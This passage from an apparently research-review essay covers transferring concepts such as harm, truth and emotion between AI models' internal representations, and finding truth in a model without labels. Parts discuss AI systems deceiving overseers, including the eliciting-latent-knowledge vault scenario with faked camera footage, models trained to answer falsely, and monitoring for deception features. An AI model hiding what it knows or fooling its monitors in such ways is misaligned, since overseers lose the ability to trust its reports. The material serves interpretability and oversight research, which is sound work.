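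The cells matched by gene activity and DNA accessibility show what can go wrong. They came from four cell lines, and in a typical run GeoWarP separated all four cleanly in both kinds of data. But it swapped two of them, skin cells and leukemia cells, when it matched one kind of data to the other. The neat clusters would not have revealed the mistake to someone who didn't know which cells were which. A search that swapped harmful and harmless texts could look just as convincing.

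CKA also needs paired items, and Schnaus and colleagues stress that no score computed only from unpaired data can reliably replace it yet. Anyone with enough pairs to compute CKA can use them to check the matching directly, which is better evidence.

### Choosing among runs without pairs

Someone with no pairs faces two decisions, which run to use and whether to trust it. There has been more progress on the first.

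The oldest approach is a score that Conneau and colleagues also used to decide when to stop training, based on the similarity between words and their supposed translations. But *Duality Regularization for Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, a 2019 paper on word translation, reports that the score does not always work well when it covers only one direction of translation, and replaces it with a weighted average of the scores for both directions.

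One can also keep the run that scores best on the method's own objective. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) tests this on image classifiers. The researchers used each map to connect the first part of one network to the last part of another, then measured how accurately the combined network classified pictures. The results depended on the objective's width setting. With a narrow width of about 0.2, higher scores among the high-scoring maps went with more accurate networks. With larger widths, every map that gave an accurate network scored high, but so did some that gave inaccurate ones. The researchers needed labeled pictures to choose the width, and the best width might differ for other models.

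Schnaus and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that without pairs there is no signal for selecting the good run. That looks too strong as a general claim, given these results and the use of cycle consistency to choose among maps between brains. But their method, GeoWarP, sensibly averages many attempts at matching clusters, so less depends on choosing one. On one combination of pictures and captions, before any refinement, a single attempt gave a FOSCTTM of 0.148, with a standard deviation of 0.088 between runs. Averaging 100 attempts reduced the FOSCTTM to 0.064 and the standard deviation to 0.006.

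Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that a result can be trusted. The galaxy data gave nearly the same score in all five runs, and that score was worse than chance. Disagreement is still a useful warning, as with the cells matched by surface proteins, where the standard deviation across runs was 0.13.

In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (November 2026), Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues argue that existing methods measure the distance between representations in an arbitrary way. They propose measuring it by how much the underlying data change on the way from one representation to the other. Two models of the same data-generating process then give the same distances, whatever their design or training, provided the data satisfy certain geometric assumptions. They prove that the correct map is identifiable exactly when the data distribution breaks every symmetry,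 which they show is normally the case. The correct matching is then the only one with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein cost.

If the assumptions hold, this removes distortion, the failure that no comparison of runs can detect. Their method also did better than all the unpaired alternatives they tested. However, if a distribution breaks a symmetry only slightly, a limited sample may not show it. It is also unclear whether two language models trained on different texts, let alone a person and a model, count as models of the same process.

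Anyone who can run both models can check the map between them with a few hundred sentences given to both. The difficulty is therefore serious mainly when such shared sentences are unavailable, as with stored embeddings from an unknown model.

### Persuading and manipulating

None of these experiments tested value concepts, so what follows is inference. One salesperson might persuade a customer to buy a house by listing its real advantages, while another might manipulate the customer by inventing a rival buyer. Descriptions of the two conversations would share a topic, a setting and most of their words.

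An alignment as coarse as the one between pictures and captions would probably not separate them. Both descriptions would fall into the same one of GeoWarP's 30 clusters, and the distances that distinguish them are the kind that match least between the two systems. Such an alignment might help someone find the region of a model's space that concerns influencing people, but not the line between acceptable and unacceptable influence.

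The prospects are better between two text models. A map that picks the right passage out of 8,192 has preserved a lot of detail, though few of those passages were near-duplicates. After centering, Dar's translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 with the true ones, so they were typically quite far from their targets. Random errors of that size would do little harm, because in 768 dimensions they would rarely point from one particular text toward another.

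Systematic errors are more worrying. If one model arranges sales conversations mainly by how friendly they sound and the other mainly by whether the seller is truthful, a rotation fitted to millions of unrelated sentences is unlikely to correct for the difference. It could then place a charming liar next to an honest seller, even if its average accuracy was close to perfect.

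## Experiments that carry a named concept from one model to another

When researchers can run two models on the same texts, they know which representations to pair, but a map that works for ordinary text may not carry a particular concept. Suppose they have used labeled examples to find a direction for harm in one model and want the corresponding direction in a second. If they still have the labeled texts, they can run them through the second model. Mapping the direction across is useful when they don't have those texts, or when the labels describe parts of the first model rather than texts. It is also a good test of whether the two models represent a concept alike, because researchers can compare the mapped direction with the second model's own.

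### Locating a direction by its angles to anchors

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) carried ten directions, which they call behavioral axes, between five families of language models.

1. In a source model, average the representations of 100 positive examples and subtract the average for 100 negative ones. For the refusal axis these are harmful and harmless requests. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction v.
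2. Run 300 anchor prompts through the same model, center their representations and scale each to length 1. These are the rows of a table Â.
3. Compute $u=\hat A v$, the cosine between the direction and each anchor. This list of 300 numbers means the same thing in every model, whatever the size of the model's representations.
4. Average the lists from several source models to get c.
5. Run the anchors through the target model to get its own table Â′, and add up its anchors with the numbers in c as weights: $v'=\hat A'^\top c$.

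The four substances from the earlier example can serve as anchors. In model A, the hardness direction has a cosine of 0.8 with diamond and ice and −0.8 with graphite and water. Adding up model B's anchors, weighted by these cosines, gives (−2.56, 0). This points in the correct direction, since hardness in model B lowers the first number.

The last step only approximately inverts the third. A direction halfway between hardness and the change from carbon to water would end up tilted about 16 degrees toward hardness in model B, because the anchors vary more along hardness. The result must also be a combination of the anchors, so with 300 anchors and representations of 4,096 numbers, a concept that none of the anchors involves could largely disappear.

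Kim and Han compared the lists of cosines for the same axis in different models. The lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi were similar, with an average cosine of 0.79, but their average cosine with Gemma's lists was only 0.19. For refusal, the cosines were 0.87 to 0.94 among the first four families and 0.23 to 0.30 between those families and Gemma. On the factual and scientific reasoning axes, Gemma's directions pointed slightly the opposite way from the other families'.

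They then trained probes on the anchor coordinates of four models' examples and applied them to the fifth. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten axes. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Axis | What it contrasts | Four families, average | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | harmful and harmless requests | 0.95 | 0.80 |
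| Mathematics | school math problems and non-math exam questions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Factual | exam questions and opinion-survey questions | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | toxic comments and news stories | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | sycophantic and other examples from one dataset | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | positive and negative film reviews | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion | angry and joyful messages | 0.77 | 0.59 |

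A second probe classified prompts by which of the ten axes they belonged to, so chance accuracy was 10%. Its accuracy averaged 83% on the four families but was 16% on Gemma. On Gemma it correctly classified 87% of the refusal prompts and 56% of the science prompts, but at most 7% for each of the other eight axes. The 87% probably doesn't show that the probe could identify refusal, because a probe that labels most prompts as refusal will be right about most of the refusal prompts.

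The two tests disagreed on mathematics. The probe for the mathematics axis alone ranked Gemma's math problems above the other questions almost perfectly, but the ten-way probe recognized only 1% of them. Shifting all of Gemma's representations by the same amount relative to the anchors preserves a ranking but not a choice among ten regions of the space. Monitoring a new model for harm would also require a threshold, which such a shift could make inaccurate.

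### When topic stands in for the concept

Four of the ten axes contrast two different datasets. A probe can separate toxic comments from news stories by recognizing what a news story looks like, without representing toxicity. The averages for these four axes are 0.94 to 1.00, while those for sentiment and emotion, where both sides come from the same kind of text, are 0.88 and 0.77. The refusal axis is better evidence, since its harmful and harmless requests come from one dataset, but it measures whether a request is harmful, which is narrower than the concept of harm.

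The ten-way test has a similar weakness. Kim and Han used only positive examples so that the probe couldn't exploit oddities of the negative ones, but most of the positive sets come from different datasets. The probe could therefore succeed by telling film reviews from math problems. The exceptions are the axes for gender bias and racial bias, which share a dataset and a question format. On Mistral, the probe classified all the gender prompts correctly but only 1% of the racial ones, apparently because it put both kinds in the gender class.

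Two details also make the method less independent of labels than it seems. First, Kim and Han chose the layer in each model by how well the labeled directions agreed across all the models, including the target. This probably mattered little, since detection was similar when they used the same relative depth in every model. Second, the anchors were not neutral. Of the 300, 80 came from safety benchmarks, and some came from the benchmarks that also supplied the axes, although no prompt appeared in both. The anchors' content seems to matter more than their number, since 75 worked almost as well as 300.

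Steering is a stricter test than detection because a direction has to change what the model does. Kim and Han added each transferred direction to Mistral's representations at strengths from −5 to +5. The table gives the change in each score between those extremes.

| Score | Transferred direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, same dataset | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
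| Refusal rate, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |
| Gender bias | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.09 |

The transferred refusal direction worked nearly as well as Mistral's own on JailbreakBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The transferred directions for sentiment and emotion had about half the effect of Mistral's own. For bias, neither the transferred direction nor Mistral's own had a consistent effect.

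The refusal rate is the share of answers that another model classified as safe, so a garbled answer could count as a refusal. Steering at these strengths could garble answers. Steering along the math axis at either extreme cut Mistral's accuracy on math problems from 64% to 4% or less, and even a random direction cut it to about 15%. But random directions barely changed the refusal rate, so damage alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

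### Emotion directions and pictures that have nothing to do with emotion

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this trouble in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They studied six emotions in three models that take both text and images. Their direction for anger is the average representation of angry examples minus the average for all six emotions, so it contrasts faces with faces or stories with stories. To connect two models, they fitted a rotation to both models' representations of 3,000 pictures from ImageNet, which is not about emotion, and also tried 3,000 faces with neutral expressions.

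The table gives results for carrying directions from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL. The last column is the average rise in the log-probability of an emotion when the researchers added its direction while Qwen3-VL processed a photograph of a face.

| Direction | Cosine with Qwen3-VL's own | Effect on the matching emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3's, without a map | near 0 | about 0 |
| Ministral-3's, rotation from ImageNet | 0.47 | 3.33 |
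| Ministral-3's, rotation from neutral faces | 0.70 | 4.11 |
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1 | 4.96 |

The rotation from ImageNet recovered about two thirds of the effect, even though the pictures had not been chosen for emotion. This is encouraging for concepts that ordinary anchors rarely involve. Faces gave a better map, so anchors from the relevant region of the space help.

A cosine of 0.47 puts the transferred direction about 62 degrees from Qwen3-VL's own, so the size of the effect is surprising. Part of the explanation may be that more than one direction can work for the same concept. Within a single model, the directions found from stories and from pictures for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31, yet they had similar steering effects. Steering was also fairly selective. Adding Qwen3-VL's emotion directions changed its answer about the emotion in 47% of photographs and its answer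 about the person's gender in 2%.

Xing and colleagues compared how the six emotion directions lie relative to one another and found that the arrangement depended more on the choice of examples than on the choice of model. With the same examples and different models, the median CKA was 0.99, and a related measure based on correlating the distances was 0.95. With the same model and different examples, these were 0.90 and 0.66. In one collection of real faces, disgust lay closer to happiness and fear lay closer to anger than in the other collections.

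For harm, this would shift some of the difficulty from the models to the people who label the examples. Two groups that disagree about euthanasia would supply different examples and could get different directions from the same model. An accurate map would carry either direction to the next model, so the disagreement would remain.

### A direction for every word

The Jacobian lens needs no labeled examples because it takes its labels from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model's last step scores each token $t$ using a vector $u_t$. A small change at an inner layer passes through the remaining layers and changes the final representation, which changes the scores. The Jacobian is the table of effects on the final representation, with one entry for each pair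 of a number in the inner representation and a number in the final one.

The effects differ from text to text. The lens therefore averages the Jacobian over a thousand texts, and over the effects on the current and all later positions:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the representation at layer ℓ, and $v_t$ is the direction at that layer that most increases, on average, the model's tendency to produce token t now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one context. Gurnee and colleagues could then identify the words that a model was inclined to produce but had not written. In safety tests, these included "leverage" and "manipulation", which did not always appear in the model's output.

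In November, Murphy and Brostow tested whether these directions carry over between models. They used 17 language models from five families to form 56 source-target pairs, each with two models of similar size from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation to the directions of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words with different stems.

Murphy and Brostow measured success mainly by how steering a model toward one word affected other words. Steering toward "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They ranked the effects on about 2,500 other words and compared them with the effects of the target model's own direction.

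| Map from source to target | Rank correlation, middle layer | Rank correlation, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map between the token vectors $u_t$ alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The rotation thus recovered 92% of what the best linear map achieved. This figure is a ratio of correlations and doesn't measure how strongly the model responds. A simpler measure is how often the intended word rose to first place among the candidates. At the middle layer, this happened 95.5% of the time with the rotation, compared with 91.7% with the linear map and 98.2% with the target's own direction.

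The third row of the table, a baseline, shows that much of the agreement already exists in the token vectors at the model's output, before the lens adds what the layers have learned. In early layers, where one might want to detect a concept, this baseline fell to between 0.44 and 0.48, while maps between lens directions stayed at about 0.85.

Stretching a space can leave a model's predictions unchanged, as the earlier example with graphite and diamond showed, so it may seem odd that a rotation does so well. But Murphy and Brostow point out that most language models rescale each inner representation to a fixed length before a layer uses it. They prove that, with the most common kind of rescaling, only a rotation combined with a uniform change of size leaves the model's behavior the same. Each model's angles are therefore meaningful, but the proof covers one model at a time, so it doesn't explain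 why two models should have similar angles.

### From words to pictures

Murphy and Brostow also rotated word directions from language models into models that process images. They made pictures with a dog in each half and added the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions to just one half. Qwen3-VL's answers placed the new object in that half in 92% of such tests, and in all of them when the directions came from Qwen3-VL itself. Qwen3-VL's developers trained it on images together with text, so a link between the two is not surprising.

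The harder case is a network that learned only to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 numbered classes and never processed any text. One rotation, fitted to fewer than 600 class names, let a language model's directions raise the network's output for the right class in all 437 combinations of models. The effect averaged 23% of what the image network's own direction produced, and 20% when the transfer ran from images to text. About two thirds of the effect was common to closely related classes. The rest was larger for the intended class than for any closely related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

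Transfer between text and text-free image networks therefore preserves a broad category more reliably than specific members of it, much as GeoWarP's alignment did without pairs. A map with this weakness might preserve "something bad happened" but lose the difference between an accident and an assault.

### What a word's direction leaves out

The main experiments used the 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words that are a single token in all five model families. This excludes "informed consent", which is two words, and the many ideas in a statement of moral limits that would take a sentence to express. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to phrases, but the rotation tests did not include them.

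A direction for the word "harm" is also a direction toward producing that word. The lens could therefore show "harm" strongly when a model is about to write "no harm was done" or quote someone who alleges harm. This makes the lens better suited to detecting what a model might say about harm than whether it represents an event as harmful. The lens can also miss a concept that affects the model's behavior but is hard for the model to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a model's features lie outside the part of the space that the lens describes.

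If a word has its own direction, you usually don't need to transfer it in practice, because you can compute the lens directly in the new model. I take the rotation experiments mainly as evidence that models share geometry at the level of effects, which makes it more likely that a map would also carry concepts that have no single word.

### Thousands of candidate features

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate concepts without anyone choosing them beforehand. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's representations from a few pieces at a time:

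$$\hat h=b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

The representation h might contain 768 numbers and the sum 16,384 terms, but nearly all the weights $z_i$ are zero for any one input. Each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature. Training adjusts the features so that the rebuilt version ĥ is close to h even though only, say, 64 are active. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "chess terms".

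Here the labels describe parts of one model, so running the same texts through another model isn't enough to reuse them. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) avoided labeling everything again by using an atlas of about 16,000 described features from the model Gemma 2 2B. They ran 500,000 texts through both Gemma and a new model, recorded how strongly each text activated each Gemma feature and each neuron in the new model, and fitted an orthogonal map between the two sets of activations. To find a concept, a user selects the atlas features whose descriptions fit it, and the map turns this selection into a direction in the new model.

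In one test, the method had to pick out the right neuron from 454 in a Llama model, all with descriptions the researchers had checked. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, so it nearly always ranked the right neuron first. Ordinary linear regression scored only 0.03, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a map free to distort the space can fit the data without preserving what matters.

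A second test was less encouraging. Puri and colleagues took 100 random atlas features, carried each one into the new model, and checked whether it picked out the same texts there. On average precision, which rewards putting the right texts near the top of the ranking, the orthogonal map scored between 0.36 and 0.49 depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.046 for chance. The neuron test was easier because it covered only neurons with reliable descriptions and built each query from many example texts. A search for harm that starts from one or two feature descriptions would be more like the second test.

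Gemma did poorly in the anchor experiment, but these results suggest that it shares much of the structure found in other models. Kim and Han also found that a Gemma 2 model stood apart from the other families. That model was the same size as the model in Puri and colleagues' atlas, yet an orthogonal map linked the atlas to Llama well. Xing and colleagues carried average emotion directions from three other models into two Gemma 3 models, where the directions still worked for steering. I suspect that describing a concept by 300 cosines loses much of the shared structure. A failed transfer is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

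### One list of features for several models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four language models. Each model has its own mapping into and out of a common list of features, and training rewards activating the same features across models on the same text. The activation strength of a typical feature had a correlation of 0.785 between models, 1.8 times as high as when the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each model and matched the features afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports comparable agreement for another common list. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 active features were the same, including for a model that was not used to train the list.

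SharedSAE's training partly rewards high agreement between models, so Ognev and colleagues also tested properties it does not reward. They scored how well each feature's description fits the texts that activate it, and these scores agreed closely between models (correlations of about 0.9). Scores for how each feature affects the model's output agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.48. A feature can therefore respond to the same texts in two models but affect their outputs differently. A monitor for a deception feature, for example, might work in both models while steering with that feature works in only one.

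### Whether the same features come back

All of this assumes that the features belong to the model and are not an accident of training the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025) cast doubt on that by showing that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the problem by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as returning in another run if its cosine similarity to some feature in that run was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. The table covers several autoencoder designs, and its second column gives the share of the variation in GPT-2's representations that the autoencoder could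 rebuild.

| Design | Variation rebuilt | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity, about 62 active | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Exactly 32 active | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Exactly 64 active | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Exactly 80 active | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Learned thresholds, about 93 active | 90% | 60% | 4% |

More data helped only up to a point. After ten billion tokens, about 8% of the features in the design with 64 active features were still unstable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an even stronger effect of the number of active features. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The exact shares depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, also uses a stricter test, which requires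 a match in both the direction that detects a feature and the direction that rebuilds it.

Most of the unstable features would be of little use in a search for values. They tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, and removing them hardly affected GPT-2's predictions. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings. The unstable features of different runs lay in much the same part of the space, so the runs seem to divide a shared region in different ways.

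Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. Eighty of their 100 true features pointed in generic directions, and nearly every run recovered them. The other 20 all lay in a single plane and were recovered only about a quarter of the time. Concepts such as harm, injury and cruelty could be crowded together in a similar way. Different runs would then find the same region but divide it into different features, and a feature labeled "harm" in one run might have no exact counterpart in the next. A probe trained on labeled cases could still detect harm from the region as a whole.

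A feature can have a convincing description without being real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, few features were stable, but automatically written descriptions could still score well. Retraining several times is a good safeguard, but it takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a check that needs only one training run, in which six statistics predicted which features would return with an AUROC of 0.87.

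Ognev and colleagues give an example of a more careful search for a chosen concept. They took 13 families of concepts from earlier research and wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each. A feature passed only if it distinguished the pairs in all four models and if the other texts that activated it most strongly also showed the concept. Most candidates failed, some because they tracked a topic that usually accompanies the concept. The few that passed included features for both ends of a scale from good to bad. A similar search for consent could compare a patient who agrees to an operation after hearing the risks with one who agrees without hearing them. A feature that responds only to operations or signatures would fail.

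## Searching one model for a concept without labels

Ognev and colleagues could check their candidate features because people had written the matched texts and knew which ones showed the concept. People can't write such texts for cases they misjudge, even if the model represents them correctly. Several methods therefore search a single model, without concept labels, for something that behaves as the target concept should.

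Most methods for searching one model without labels look for truth rather than harm or consent, but finding truth could help with those concepts too. If we could read from a model's representations whether a statement is true, we could test "this treatment harmed the patient" without relying on the model's answer.

### The tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem with an example in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. In one of them, the diamond disappears but something in front of the lens makes it seem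 to be still there, so people would approve of the footage. The predictor could hardly predict that footage correctly without representing the tampering, so it should contain latent knowledge of the tampering that its output does not reveal.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, another network that takes the predictor's representations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the answers in cases they understand and hope the reporter will also be right in cases they don't.

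Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human concepts. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in the building, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
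|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | no | no | no |
| A thief fakes the footage perfectly | no | no | yes |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, and the two reporters agree on those, so both fit the training data perfectly. People would label the last case "yes", so adding it would make training favor the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, but they had no argument that it must. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled those too.

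In the earlier example of the unnoticed poisoning, a human simulator would likewise answer that the victim is fine.

### A statement and its negation

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method intended to work without any human answers. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and CCS relies on the researchers' expectation that few other features follow this pattern.

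The method turns each question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a text $x^+$ that ends in "Yes" and a text $x^-$ that ends in "No". The model's representations of these differ partly because the last words differ, so the method subtracts from each representation the average for all texts with the same ending. A linear probe then turns each representation into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average, over all questions, of

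$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

Neither term uses the correct answers. The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1, for a loss of 0.01. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9 has the same loss, and reversing the sign of all the probe's weights swaps the two values for every question. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also describe a way to decide without labels. If we join a statement from each group with "and", the result is false whichever group is true, so the group the probe puts it in should be the false one.

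On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The gain over the models' answers was modest, but the aim was to find the truth when those answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore began the prompts with a series of incorrectly answered questions. This did little to lower most models' accuracy, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82% on the same model. When CCS instead used representations from the part of the network that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The test also resembled deception less than it might seem, because correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect on the models.

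### Other features with the same pattern

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss does not single out truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The same is true for any other yes-or-no feature of the question. The paper also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but sorts the questions in any chosen way.

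These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, or even that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also ran experiments. In one, they took prompts containing positive or negative film reviews and added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many training runs the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

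A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, Alice, who thought a randomly chosen half of the reviews were positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. That explanation fits less easily with another experiment, in which Alice correctly named the topic of several example texts but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, for which the prompt included no opinion, almost half of the CCS runs predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given.

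CCS also made much the same predictions as a standard technique that finds the direction along which the paired representations differ most. The consistency requirement therefore seems to add little, and both methods tend to find whichever feature is most prominent. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the representations still contained the information about the reviews.

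Burns had already suggested in 2022 that if only a few features behave like truth, people can list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. A few labeled questions would eliminate most of these candidates. For example, a question about whether black cats bring bad luck would separate superstition from truth. But such questions would not separate the truth from what the best-informed people believe, which is the distinction needed for the vault.

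*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses this problem by grouping the representations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. This should remove a difference as obvious as the one between "Banana" and "Shed". The method can remove a distraction that forms its own clusters, but truth may still not be the most prominent feature left.

### Models with known wrong answers

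To test whether a probe finds the truth when a model's answers are false, researchers need a model that answers falsely when they know the true answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Each model learned to answer one type of question correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. When the prompt contained Bob, the addition models accepted a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

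In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured how far each probe closed the gap between the average AUROC of a probe that learned Bob's answers (0.53) and that of a probe that learned the truth from Alice's prompts (0.87).

| Method | Trained on | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
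| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Direction of greatest difference | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Direction of greatest difference | all questions | 36% |
| CCS | all questions | 15% |

The labeled probe's result is encouraging because the probe was trained without any examples in which the model's answer differed from the truth. It closed 89% of the gap when the questions were no harder than those it was trained on. However, the researchers created Bob by changing the original models only slightly, which may have left the models' representations of the truth largely intact.

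CCS did much worse when it learned from all the questions, which is how someone would use it if they didn't know when the model's answers were false. This is probably because the answer the model is about to give, like the truth, is consistent across a statement and its negation. The two match in Alice's prompts, but once Bob's prompts are included, the probe can learn either the truth or the model's answer. Even the methods listed as unsupervised in the table needed some labels to decide which end of the direction meant true.

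Mallen and colleagues had more success with the less ambitious goal of detecting unusual probe outputs. They recorded what outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged any that differed. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, but it doesn't give the correct answer.

### Labels that predict one another

Unsupervised elicitation is the broader attempt to get accurate answers from a model without supplying any correct ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took a different route to it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. For a set D of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, it maximizes

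$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples})-I(D).$$

P is the probability that the language model assigns to a label given the other examples and their labels. The sum is high when all the labels follow a single rule that the model can infer. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled true, and α balances the sum against this count. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time. It occasionally accepts a change that lowers the score, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

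Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging math solutions and common misconceptions. The researchers also tested the method on pairs of blog posts, where the task was to pick the one written by a man. It was right 80% of the time, as good as training on the correct answers. Human judges were right 60% of the time, so their labels could not have taught the model to do this so well.

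One task comes close to testing a value-relevant concept. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label which of two answers was "more helpful and harmless", and its labels worked better than those from individual crowdworkers. They then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained on human labels, and higher on safety. But the crowdworker test used the majority vote of four people as the correct answer, so it shows that the model represents what most people would call harmless but can't show whether it represents anything beyond that.

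ICM can only find concepts that the model already connects with the question. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance at picking the poem that person would prefer. A search for a disputed idea of harm could fail in a similar way, because the model might settle on a more common idea that fits the word equally well.

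### When another concept is more prominent

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy because they rarely contain a feature more prominent than truth. They tested CCS and several other methods, including a method related to ICM that needs less compute and had reached similar accuracy in earlier work.

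They first gave the models pairs of math solutions, with an irrelevant feature added to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

Two tests used naturally occurring features. In the first, the prompt was a question about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In the second, the question was whether online comments were sexually explicit, and most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. This suggests that a search for harm could find the wrong concept, because harm is closely related to other prominent concepts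 such as toxicity, illegality and rudeness.

Another problem is that harmful examples are usually rare. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on computer commands that were all or nearly all safe, then tested whether they ranked malicious commands as more suspicious. Only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and it was trained with labels on a much easier task, judging whether one thing is larger than another. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Combining many probes, or combining CCS with labeled easy questions, helped only sometimes.

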